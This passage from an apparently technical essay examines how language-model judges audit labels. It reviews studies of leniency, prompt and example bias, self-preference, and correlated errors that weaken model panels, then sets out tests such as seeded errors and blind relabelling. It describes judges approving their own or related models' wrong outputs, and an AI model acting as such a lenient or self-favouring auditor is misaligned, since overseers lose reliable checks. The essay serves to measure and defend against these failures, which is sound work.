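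The reference labels have a weakness too. When at least 90% of the setups gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used it as the reference, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. They resolved only the other 47 by hand. If nearly all the judges approved a wrong answer, the study would count their verdict as correct. Real accuracy may therefore be lower than 96.5%, and this method can't detect leniency that all the judges share.

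The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The table gives the average difference between two setups that were identical except for one choice.

| What differed | Difference in the share of errors that were false approvals | Different verdicts, all 600 answers | Different verdicts, 47 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 23.2 points | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt detail | 18.1 points | 2.5% | 17.5% |
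| Reasoning effort | 2.3 points | 2.0% | 13.5% |

The models differed most in the direction of their errors on 124 answers where at least 90% of the setups, but not all, agreed. All the errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made on these answers were false approvals, while all those made by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b were false rejections. This split rests on few cases, because a typical setup can have made at most about 12 errors on these answers. Still, a company's approval rate may change if it replaces its auditor with an equally accurate model, particularly if many of its labels are debatable.

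Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheap models and low reasoning effort because these choices barely affect accuracy. That is poor advice for an audit meant to catch wrong labels, since about four in five errors with the minimal prompt were false approvals. Their advice to check the direction of a judge's errors as well as its accuracy is more useful.

They also tested how the scoring scale affects a judge's ratings. The same ten models rated the toxicity of 521 sentences. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the models rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than human annotators did, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The researchers suspect that the models treated the zero in the middle as "neutral" instead of "halfway". If an auditor scores each label and the company approves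 every label above a cut-off, changing the scale could change the approval rate.

### Worked examples that lean one way

Prompts often include a few worked examples, and the verdicts in those examples can influence the judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using Llama 3.1 8B to check another model's answers to questions about videos against the correct answers. They included four examples in each prompt and varied how many ended in approval.

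The study used 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and tested every prompt on the same answers. Two people labelled all the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the roughly 15% on which they disagreed. The true approval and rejection rates below are for NExT-QA and come from the paper's error counts.

| Approvals among the four examples | Approval rate, NExT-QA | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Approval rate, MSVD-QA |
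|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 61.5% |
| 2 (different examples) | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 83.0% |
| Human labels | 56.5% | | | 63.5% |

When three of the examples were approvals, the judge's approval rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With only one approval, its rate stayed within 1.5 points of people's on both. Three approving examples gave this judge nearly the same rates as the auditor in the support-message example, which approves 96% of correct labels and rejects 25% of wrong ones.

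The examples mainly lowered the judge's threshold, without much changing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On NExT-QA, its d′, which measures that ability, was about 0.8 with three approvals and between 0.4 and 0.9 with the other sets. Raw agreement with the human labels would not have revealed the problem, because it was 63.5% with three approvals and ranged from 59.0% to 68.5% with the other sets.

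It is less clear why examples skewed towards rejection had no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards approval, so approving examples reinforce that tendency while rejecting ones first have to overcome it. But with balanced examples, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and a similar number on MSVD-QA. If it started out neither lenient nor strict, an equal skew towards rejection should have lowered the approval rate about as much as the skew towards approval raised it.

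The asymmetry may come from the particular examples. Only one set had three approvals and only one had a single approval, and the set with three also had a different mix of question types. The researchers argue that the mix can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because the judge's approval rate varied by only about nine points across question types. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, and testing several sets with each number of approvals would settle the question.

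The judge is also a small model from 2024, the same one that lost 10.2 points of accuracy under the lenient persona in *SLMJury*. Stronger judges may be less sensitive to their examples, but the study doesn't include any.

The researchers also tried prompts with a single example. Approval rates were 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example ended in approval. This is weaker evidence, because the model that wrote the answers saw the same examples, so the answers could change too. The approval rate also varied widely with the choice of example. It ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five examples on NExT-QA, and one approving example produced a slightly lower rate than one rejecting example.

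The lenient judges of student feedback had a prompt whose single worked example ended in approval. That may have made them more lenient, but these results are too uneven to show by how much. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging the results over at least four sets of examples. Balancing is easy, but it doesn't make a poor judge reliable. With two approvals and two rejections, this judge still approved between 38% and 48% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset and the examples.

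## Whether a different model is an independent check

A second model can expose a wrong label only if it doesn't make the same mistake. When both models misread a message in the same way, the auditor approves the wrong label. An auditor's value therefore depends on how many errors it makes and how much they overlap with the annotator's.

Suppose an annotator mislabels 100 of 1,000 support messages, and an auditor that labels the same messages blind also mislabels 100. A program flags every message where the two labels differ. If the mistakes are independent, the auditor mislabels about 10 of the 100 messages the annotator got wrong, the same 10% rate as on the other messages. If the auditor shares half of the annotator's mistakes, it mislabels 50 of them.

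| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that escape | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Correct labels flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Labels that match | 820 (82%) | 900 (90%) |
| Share of matching labels that are correct | 98.8% | 94.4% |

Both auditors are 90% accurate, but the second misses five times as many errors and still has the higher match rate. A company that chose its auditor by match rate would pick the worse one. The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong label, as they must when there are only two categories. With more categories, some of the 10 errors that the independent auditor misses would also show up as disagreements.

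### Self-preference and shared error

A model may approve its own bad label for two reasons. One is self-preference, where the model favours output because it produced that output or because the output resembles its own. The other is shared error, where the annotator and the auditor make the same mistake. An auditor that classifies the double-charge message as a billing problem will approve that label whoever assigned it. Hiding the label's source may reduce self-preference, but it won't correct a shared error, and neither will switching to another model that makes the same mistake.

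A judge that passes its own bad work may be favoring itself or may be lenient toward every model, so a test for self-preference has to compare how it judges its own failures and other models' failures. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) made this comparison for 12 models, using requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas" or passing a software test. On writing instructions, most judges wrongly passed their own failures slightly more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two judges. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely.

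GPT-5's ratio could reflect favouritism or a blind spot that affects both its writing and its judging. It judged 97% of the code requirements correctly, so it seldom passed failures in code it hadn't written. GPT-5 had already failed to avoid the bugs in its own code, so it might have missed them in anyone's code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for task difficulty and judge quality, but those controls may not rule out a blind spot specific to one model.

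*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test. In the usual experiment, a judge compares its own inferior answer with a better one from another model. The new test replaces the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model. If the judge still picks the inferior answer as often, the cause is the difficulty of the question, because its own answer is no longer an option. Across 16 models and nine datasets, question difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

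Some of the effect remained. On one set of open-ended questions, when Qwen2.5 32B's own answer was the worse of two, it gave that answer a 22.3% chance of being the better one, 11.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. The models in these experiments are old, and choosing between two answers gives a judge more opportunity to favour its own than approving a single label does.

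*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to auditing bare labels. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the choices from 1 to 7. As with category labels, the models picked from ready-made options, so a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. The choices still differed enough by model that a simple classifier identified the source 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

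When the judges didn't know the source of a choice, self-preference disappeared, after controlling for the quality of the choices and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But choices scored about 0.4 points higher on average when the prompt described them as "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of their true source. All ten judges showed this effect, which is a good reason not to tell an auditor where a label came from.

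Crediting answers to other kinds of sources can also change a model's verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 62% of the time when the prompt credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the credits were swapped. GPT-4o's explanations for its choices never mentioned the credited sources.

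Hiding an answer's source doesn't stop a model from missing its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis allowed for each checker's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were. Shared error would produce this result, since the same model wrote and checked the answer.

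### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using another company's model avoids the most obvious overlap, but the two models can still share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random picks.

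When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. After controlling for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two points in the first set and seven in the second. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A different developer is therefore weak evidence that an auditor is independent.

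These percentages count only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that depends on both how often the models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. It runs each model five times on every question and counts how often a run from one model and a run from the other give the same wrong answer.

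Overlap can also make one annotator look better than another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Ranking the two by this judge's approval rate would have put the less accurate model first.

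For all nine judges, approval rose with similarity between the judge and the judged model, after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to interviewers favouring candidates like themselves. Shared error explains the pattern at least as well. They measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlap, and a judge that would have given the same wrong answer has no basis for rejecting it.

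Some errors are hard for any model to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to difficult maths problems. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably just harder to detect, rather than a blind spot Gemini has for its own work.

This makes it hard to measure how much a different model helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate the approved answers were than the full set of answers. That gain would be two points in the support-message example. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from another family. Models that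 were better at solving the problems approved more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of partners. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, while the other families include many weaker models, which make more errors and more obvious ones. Lu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, which fits the overlap explanation. In the tutoring study, self-checking worked better than cross-checking, but that result rests on much less evidence.

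An auditor's confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models missed the same six questions, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was too small to show that their errors coincided more often than chance would predict.

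### Does a different reviewer find different errors?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared reviews by the same model and by different ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the errors they found, and a program matched their findings to the planted ones.

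Song tested ten conditions with 90 review sessions each. SR is self-review in the session that produced the text, and SR2 is a second pass in that session. SA is a sub-agent, which is the same model in a new session. CCR is cross-context review, in which the same model sees only the text in a new session. XMR is cross-model review and is followed by the reviewer's abbreviation, which is GPT for GPT-5.4, GePro for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Ge for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A final R means restricted, so the reviewer saw the text but not the request that Claude had answered.

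Precision here is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines them.

| Condition | Reviewer | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMR-GPT | GPT-5.4 | Request and text | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| XMR-GPT-R | GPT-5.4 | Text | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| XMR-GePro-R | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
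| CCR | Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| SR | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| XMR-Ge-R | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| XMR-GePro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and text | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| XMR-Ge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and text | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| SA | Claude Opus 4.6 | Request and text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
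| SR2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, compared with 27% to 29% for the two best same-model conditions, but its lead over CCR was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than CCR. Using a different model therefore did not guarantee a better review, and the reviewer's ability may have mattered more than its independence.

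Hiding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to assess the text itself instead of checking it against requirements. These differences are small and untested, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

Combining reviewers gave the clearest benefit. In the first run of each condition, CCR found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4, which also saw only the text, found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two CCR reviews together found only 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But on the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. Much of the gain may therefore have come from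 adding a stronger reviewer.

The two reviewers in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. They missed 65 of the 150 errors in common, compared with the 54 or so expected if they had missed errors independently.

Using a different model also introduced new mistakes. The cross-model reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms, and Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewer's own assumptions. In 136 of those, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist. Nobody checked the search results by hand. Some of the 1,995 may have been real errors, because the program counted only reports of planted errors as correct.

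Several weaknesses could affect the comparison between models. The program matched findings partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 CCR reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's matches. CCR's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in the first run to 37 and 29 in the others. Song couldn't check the same-model records against the original output and excluded one run whose origin was doubtful.

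A more basic limit is that Claude planted the errors on purpose. The study therefore can't show whether a different model is better at catching errors the annotator makes unintentionally, which is where independence should help most.

### Why panels help less than their size suggests

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to Song's mixed pair raised the number of errors found only from 85 to 87. Adding another judge to a panel often adds little, because its verdicts mostly duplicate those of the others.

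Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether different models make independent mistakes on a labelling task. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

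Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The nine judges had an average φ of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. In the opening example, the auditor shares half of the annotator's mistakes, which gives a φ of 0.44, close to the average Kohli found.

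The judges with the most similar errors came from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. All nine chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong.

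Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, use a model that predicts how much a vote will help. It gives each item its own probability q that a judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with two settings:

α = p·s and β = (1 − p)·s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

The average accuracy of one vote is p, and ρ is the correlation between votes. When ρ is close to 0, every item has nearly the same q and the votes are almost independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is near 0 or 1 for almost every item, so the judges are nearly all right or nearly all wrong and extra votes change nothing. For a majority of three, the model gives:

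accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) · (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

With p = 0.8 and independent votes, three judges gain 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 9.6 points. If ρ is 0.4, the last factor is 0.36 / 1.4 = 0.26, which cuts the gain to 2.5 points. The same model gives these results for larger votes and higher correlations:

| Correlation between votes (ρ) | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
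| 0.4 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When Yang and colleagues ran the same judge several times on a set of difficult comparisons, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. On that set, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions from the model above were typically off by 0.8. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes. Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

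The model also fits Kohli's panel of nine judges. With p = 0.675 and ρ = 0.391, it predicts that a majority will be right on 71% of the items, all nine will be right on 288 items, and all nine will be wrong on 47. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%, with all nine right on 290 items and all nine wrong on 51.

Correlation also limits the harm voting can do. In the support-message example, a vote over three independent runs raised false approvals from 75 to about 84. If ρ were 0.7, the number after the vote would be between 75 and 76.

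In the student-feedback study, Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5%. The 14 judges unanimously caught only 2% of the invalid comments and unanimously missed about 26%, or roughly 118 of the 453. If each judge had missed 80% of the invalid comments independently of the others, all 14 would have missed only about 20.

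None of the 14 judges voted to reject those 118 comments, so no voting rule could have caught them, not even one that lets a few judges veto a label. This doesn't prove that the judges had learned the same falsehoods, because some errors may be hard to find and the judges all saw the same lenient worked example.

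## Tests that expose a lenient or self-agreeing auditor

A 94% approval rate can mean that the labels are good or that the auditor approves almost anything. A company can find out which by testing the auditor on labels already known to be right or wrong, or by checking whether the auditor contradicts itself. Checking for contradictions takes less work because it doesn't require reference labels, but an auditor that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

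### Seeding known errors

For this test, a company gives wrong labels to some messages whose correct labels people have agreed on. It mixes these seeded errors with ordinary labels, using the same prompt and format, and counts how many of the errors the auditor rejects. If the ordinary labels come with the annotator's explanations, the seeded errors need explanations too, or they will stand out.

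Suppose the auditor rejects 25 of 100 seeded errors. Its estimated true rejection rate is 25%, but another 100 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share rejected, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 18% to 34%, so even at the upper limit the auditor approves about two thirds of the wrong labels. With 100 rejections out of 400 seeds, the interval narrows to between 21% and 29%.

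The test also needs labels known to be correct, because an auditor that rejected everything would catch every planted error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, assembled 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions to maths problems, with the same mix of sources in each set. They could then measure an auditor's threshold for accepting a solution separately from its ability to tell correct solutions from faulty ones.

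People should also check that each seeded error really is an error. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method for checking translations of mathematics into formal, machine-readable statements. On one dataset, the method accepted three translations that had been labelled incorrect. All three were ambiguous or mislabelled, and after expert review the researchers would have marked two of them correct.

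### Making the seeded errors hard enough

Random wrong labels are usually too easy to catch. With ten categories, most random swaps produce obvious errors, such as labelling "I forgot my password" a delivery problem. A competent annotator rarely makes that kind of mistake and more often confuses similar categories.

Suppose an auditor rejects 90% of glaring errors and 20% of near misses. If 80 of 100 seeded errors are glaring and the rest are near misses, it will reject 76 of the 100. If only 10% of the annotator's real errors are glaring, it will reject 27% of all the real errors. The test would make the auditor look almost three times as good at catching errors as it is.

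The most realistic near misses copy the annotator's mistakes. People label a few hundred messages, and the company compares their labels with the annotator's to count which categories it confuses. If the annotator often labels closure requests as billing problems but rarely does the reverse, the seeded errors should follow the same pattern. If there are too few mistakes to copy, a model can suggest the second most plausible label for each message, and people can confirm that it is wrong. This model should not be the auditor, which may easily reject a label it ranked second itself.

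Another option is to write new messages. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026), GPT-4 wrote 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 safe ones that looked dangerous and 900 borderline cases. They were used to train a classifier, but the same approach works for seeded errors. For example, a customer could complain about a charge for three sentences and then ask to close the account in the last one, with "billing problem" as the seeded wrong label.

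A test can also control how wrong a label is. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) needed reference answers of different quality. They had one model write an answer to fit the description of a given score and a second model check the fit, repeating this until the answer matched. A company could use the same method to write messages that support a label strongly, partly or barely, and see where the auditor starts to reject the label.

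### An example with course reviews

In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (May 2026) tested an auditor with seeded errors and had people check some of the labels it had audited. The generator, gpt-5-nano, wrote 10,000 course reviews from assigned labels such as "workload: negative". A review might not express its assigned labels, so gpt-4.1-mini audited every label against the text.

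For the seeded-error test, Aperstein and Apartsin used two collections of human-labelled student feedback. They prepared three versions of each sampled review: one with the human labels, one with the sentiments reversed, and one with an inserted label for a topic the review didn't mention. This gave 1,200 versions and 2,482 decisions about individual labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from a different model family than the generator, audited the same versions.

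| | gpt-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels approved | 69% | not given |
| Reversed labels rejected | 89% | not given |
| Inserted labels rejected | 87% | not given |
| Share of approved labels that were correct | 88% | 89% |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.56 | 0.62 |

By these figures, gpt-4.1-mini is a strict auditor. It rejected almost a third of correct labels and approved only about one in eight wrong ones. But many of the seeded errors were probably easy to catch, because reversing a sentiment turns praise into a complaint. Inserted labels were harder to catch in reviews that covered more topics. The auditor rejected 90% of them in reviews with one label but only 74% in reviews with three or more.

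The auditor was more lenient with the generator's real errors than with the seeded ones, of which it approved only 11% to 13%. Three people checked 610 assigned labels in 300 of the generated reviews, seeing each topic but not the assigned sentiment. Their majority verdict matched the assigned sentiment for only 38% of the labels, but the auditor's scores for the same reviews imply that it approved about 56%. Even if it approved every label that people agreed with, it must also have approved at least 18 of the other 62 in every 100 labels, or 29%.

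Part of this gap may come from the human labels, because the three people often disagreed about sentiment (kappa 0.49). They agreed more on whether a topic was present (kappa 0.70), but the auditor was too generous there too. In the quarter of the sample with the highest audit scores, the auditor had approved every label, yet in 21% of cases at least two of the three people did not find the topic.

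Aperstein and Apartsin take Gemini's higher kappa as evidence that gpt-4.1-mini's agreement with people doesn't come from habits it shares with the generator. That is reasonable, but students wrote all the reviews in that test, so it can't show whether gpt-4.1-mini favours the generator's work. In a more direct check, three models audited 250 of the generated reviews. GPT-5.2 found 77% of the assigned topics in the text, Llama 3.3 70B found 74%, and GLM-4.6 found 73%. If GPT-5.2 favours the generator, a related model, the effect on this measure is probably small.

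### Showing two incompatible labels for one item

This test needs no reference labels. The company chooses messages that can have only one label under its rules. For each message, it pairs the annotator's label with a similar one that can't also be correct under those rules. The auditor judges each label in a separate conversation, and the company counts how often the auditor approves both.

At most one of the two labels can be right, so whenever the auditor approves both, it approves at least one wrong label. If it approves both labels for 144 of 200 messages, it has approved at least 144 wrong labels. We would expect this result from the auditor in the running example if one label in each pair is correct and the two verdicts are independent, since it would approve both labels for 96% × 75% = 72% of the 200 messages.

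Separate conversations matter because an auditor that sees both labels can compare them, which it can't do in the real audit. Earlier checks in the same conversation can also change how readily it reports an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that models raised fewer false alarms about correct solutions when the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different solution. The false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length.

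An auditor that approves only the wrong label in a pair will pass this test. The test also doesn't work if both labels can be correct. For example, a refund request for a lost parcel could count as both a billing and a delivery problem unless the company has a rule for it.

### Changing the strictness of the prompt

The company measures how much an approval rate depends on tolerance by auditing the same labels with strict, neutral and tolerant prompts, keeping everything else the same. The set should include some labels known to be correct and some known to be wrong. The company also needs to rerun the neutral prompt, once unchanged and once reworded with the same meaning, to see how many verdicts change when strictness stays the same.

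Suppose the tolerant prompt raises approval of correct labels from 93% to 97% and approval of wrong labels from 30% to 60%. In a set with 900 correct and 100 wrong labels, the auditor approves 36 more correct labels and 30 more wrong ones. The overall approval rate rises by 6.6 points, and almost half of that increase comes from wrong labels. If the auditor instead approves wrong labels at nearly the same high rate under both the neutral and tolerant prompts, it may be lenient by default.

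Some models respond to only one kind of instruction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told five models to be very lenient or very strict. The lenient instruction cut Ministral 3 14B's false alarms by 13.9 points but Qwen3.6 35B-A3B's by only 1.8, which could have been chance. The strict instruction raised the Qwen model's false alarms by 12.3 points. A company that tried only the lenient instruction could wrongly conclude that this model ignores instructions about strictness. Two Gemma 4 models barely responded to either instruction, so their verdicts were stable but not necessarily right.

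Switching the policy in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, which shows how large the effect can be when the prompts also change the rules. If a tolerant prompt has the auditor judge whether a label is defensible, the company also needs reference labels for that question.

### Comparing approval with blind relabelling

The same model can audit a shown label in one conversation and label the message blind in another. The useful figure is how often it approves a label that it would not have chosen. Here is a possible result for 1,000 messages:

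| | Blind choice is the same label | Blind choice is another label |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the shown label | 850 | 89 |
| Rejects the shown label | 10 | 51 |

The model approved the annotator's label for 93.9% of the messages but chose that label itself for only 86.0%. The 89 messages in the top right, where it approved the annotator's label but chose a different one, should be investigated. The model may have anchored on the shown label or considered both labels acceptable, and people can read a sample to find out which. The 10 messages in the bottom left, where it rejected the annotator's label but chose the same one, are also contradictions. A large number of these would probably come from random variation or an overly strict prompt.

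The 850 matching answers may still include mistakes that both models make. The blind prompt must also contain everything the auditor needs to choose a label. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three models relabelled 150 failed runs by AI agents, choosing from seven types of failure. They never chose two of the types, which accounted for 45 of the original labels, because the researchers had removed the technical flags that define them. For the other five types, the original label matched the majority choice in 77% of the runs where at least two models agreed. Counting the 45 as disagreements would have mistaken a fault in the test for errors in the labels.

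### Measuring random variation

To measure how much verdicts vary by chance, the company repeats the audit with the same prompt and settings and counts the verdicts that change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts change between two runs. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the approval rate will usually move by no more than 1.4 points. Chance could then explain a one-point gap between two prompts but would be unlikely to explain a five-point gap.

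A single run per item can also hide a real effect. If a new prompt raises the chance of approving a label from 60% to 90%, the most likely verdict is "approve" under both the old prompt and the new one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore had each model judge every item eight times at temperature 0.7, which allows some randomness, and measured how often the model reported an error in a correct solution. Repeated runs don't expose an auditor that makes the same mistake every time.

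### Testing for favouritism within a model family

A grid shows whether an auditor is especially lenient with its relatives. Several annotators label the same messages, people identify the wrong labels, and every auditor checks every annotator's work. The company then calculates the share of wrong labels approved for each pairing. Suppose two families give these results:

| | Annotator A's wrong labels | Annotator B's wrong labels |
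|---|---|---|
| Approved by auditor A | 70% | 50% |
| Approved by auditor B | 50% | 40% |

Auditor A approves 20 points more of the errors made by its relative, annotator A, than of those made by annotator B. But auditor B also approves 10 points more of annotator A's errors, so annotator A's errors are probably harder to catch. That leaves 10 points of excess approval within families. The excess could come from either auditor, since auditor B may also be lenient with its own relative. Adding an auditor from a third family helps to show how much comes from each.

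The grid needs many wrong labels. With 100 wrong labels per annotator and independent verdicts, the 95% margin on that 10-point excess is about 19 points either way, and bringing it below 10 points takes about 400 per annotator. The grid also can't distinguish favouritism from shared error.

*MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for use in the German public sector, has a sampling plan that suits such a grid. For each measure, every judge scored the same 200 outputs, with 40 from each of three models that also served as judges and 80 from other models.

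In Aperstein and Apartsin's study, GPT-5.2 audited reviews that four models had written from the same 150 prompts. It approved 76% of the assigned sentiment labels in gpt-5-nano's reviews, 79% in Llama 3.3 70B's, 86% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 90% in GLM-4.6's. The rate was lowest for gpt-5-nano, GPT-5.2's relative, but this doesn't rule out favouritism, because without reference labels nobody knows whether the true share of correct labels was 76% or lower.

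### Reviewing approvals as well as rejections

Reviewing only the rejected labels misses the errors that the auditor approved. People may still do it because the rejected labels are few and look suspicious. In the support-message example, reviewers would read 61 rejections and find 25 errors and 36 false alarms, but they would miss the 75 errors among the approved labels.

A better procedure is to draw random samples of approvals and rejections, shuffle them together and hide the verdicts from reviewers. If reviewers find 16 wrong labels among 200 approvals, or 8%, the 95% interval is about 5% to 13%, so the 939 approvals probably contain between 47 and 118 errors. Combined with the 25 errors found among the rejections, this gives a true rejection rate between about 17% and 35%. Unlike the seeded-error test, this procedure uses mistakes that the annotator really made. Its main drawback is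 that reviewers must read many approvals to find a few errors.

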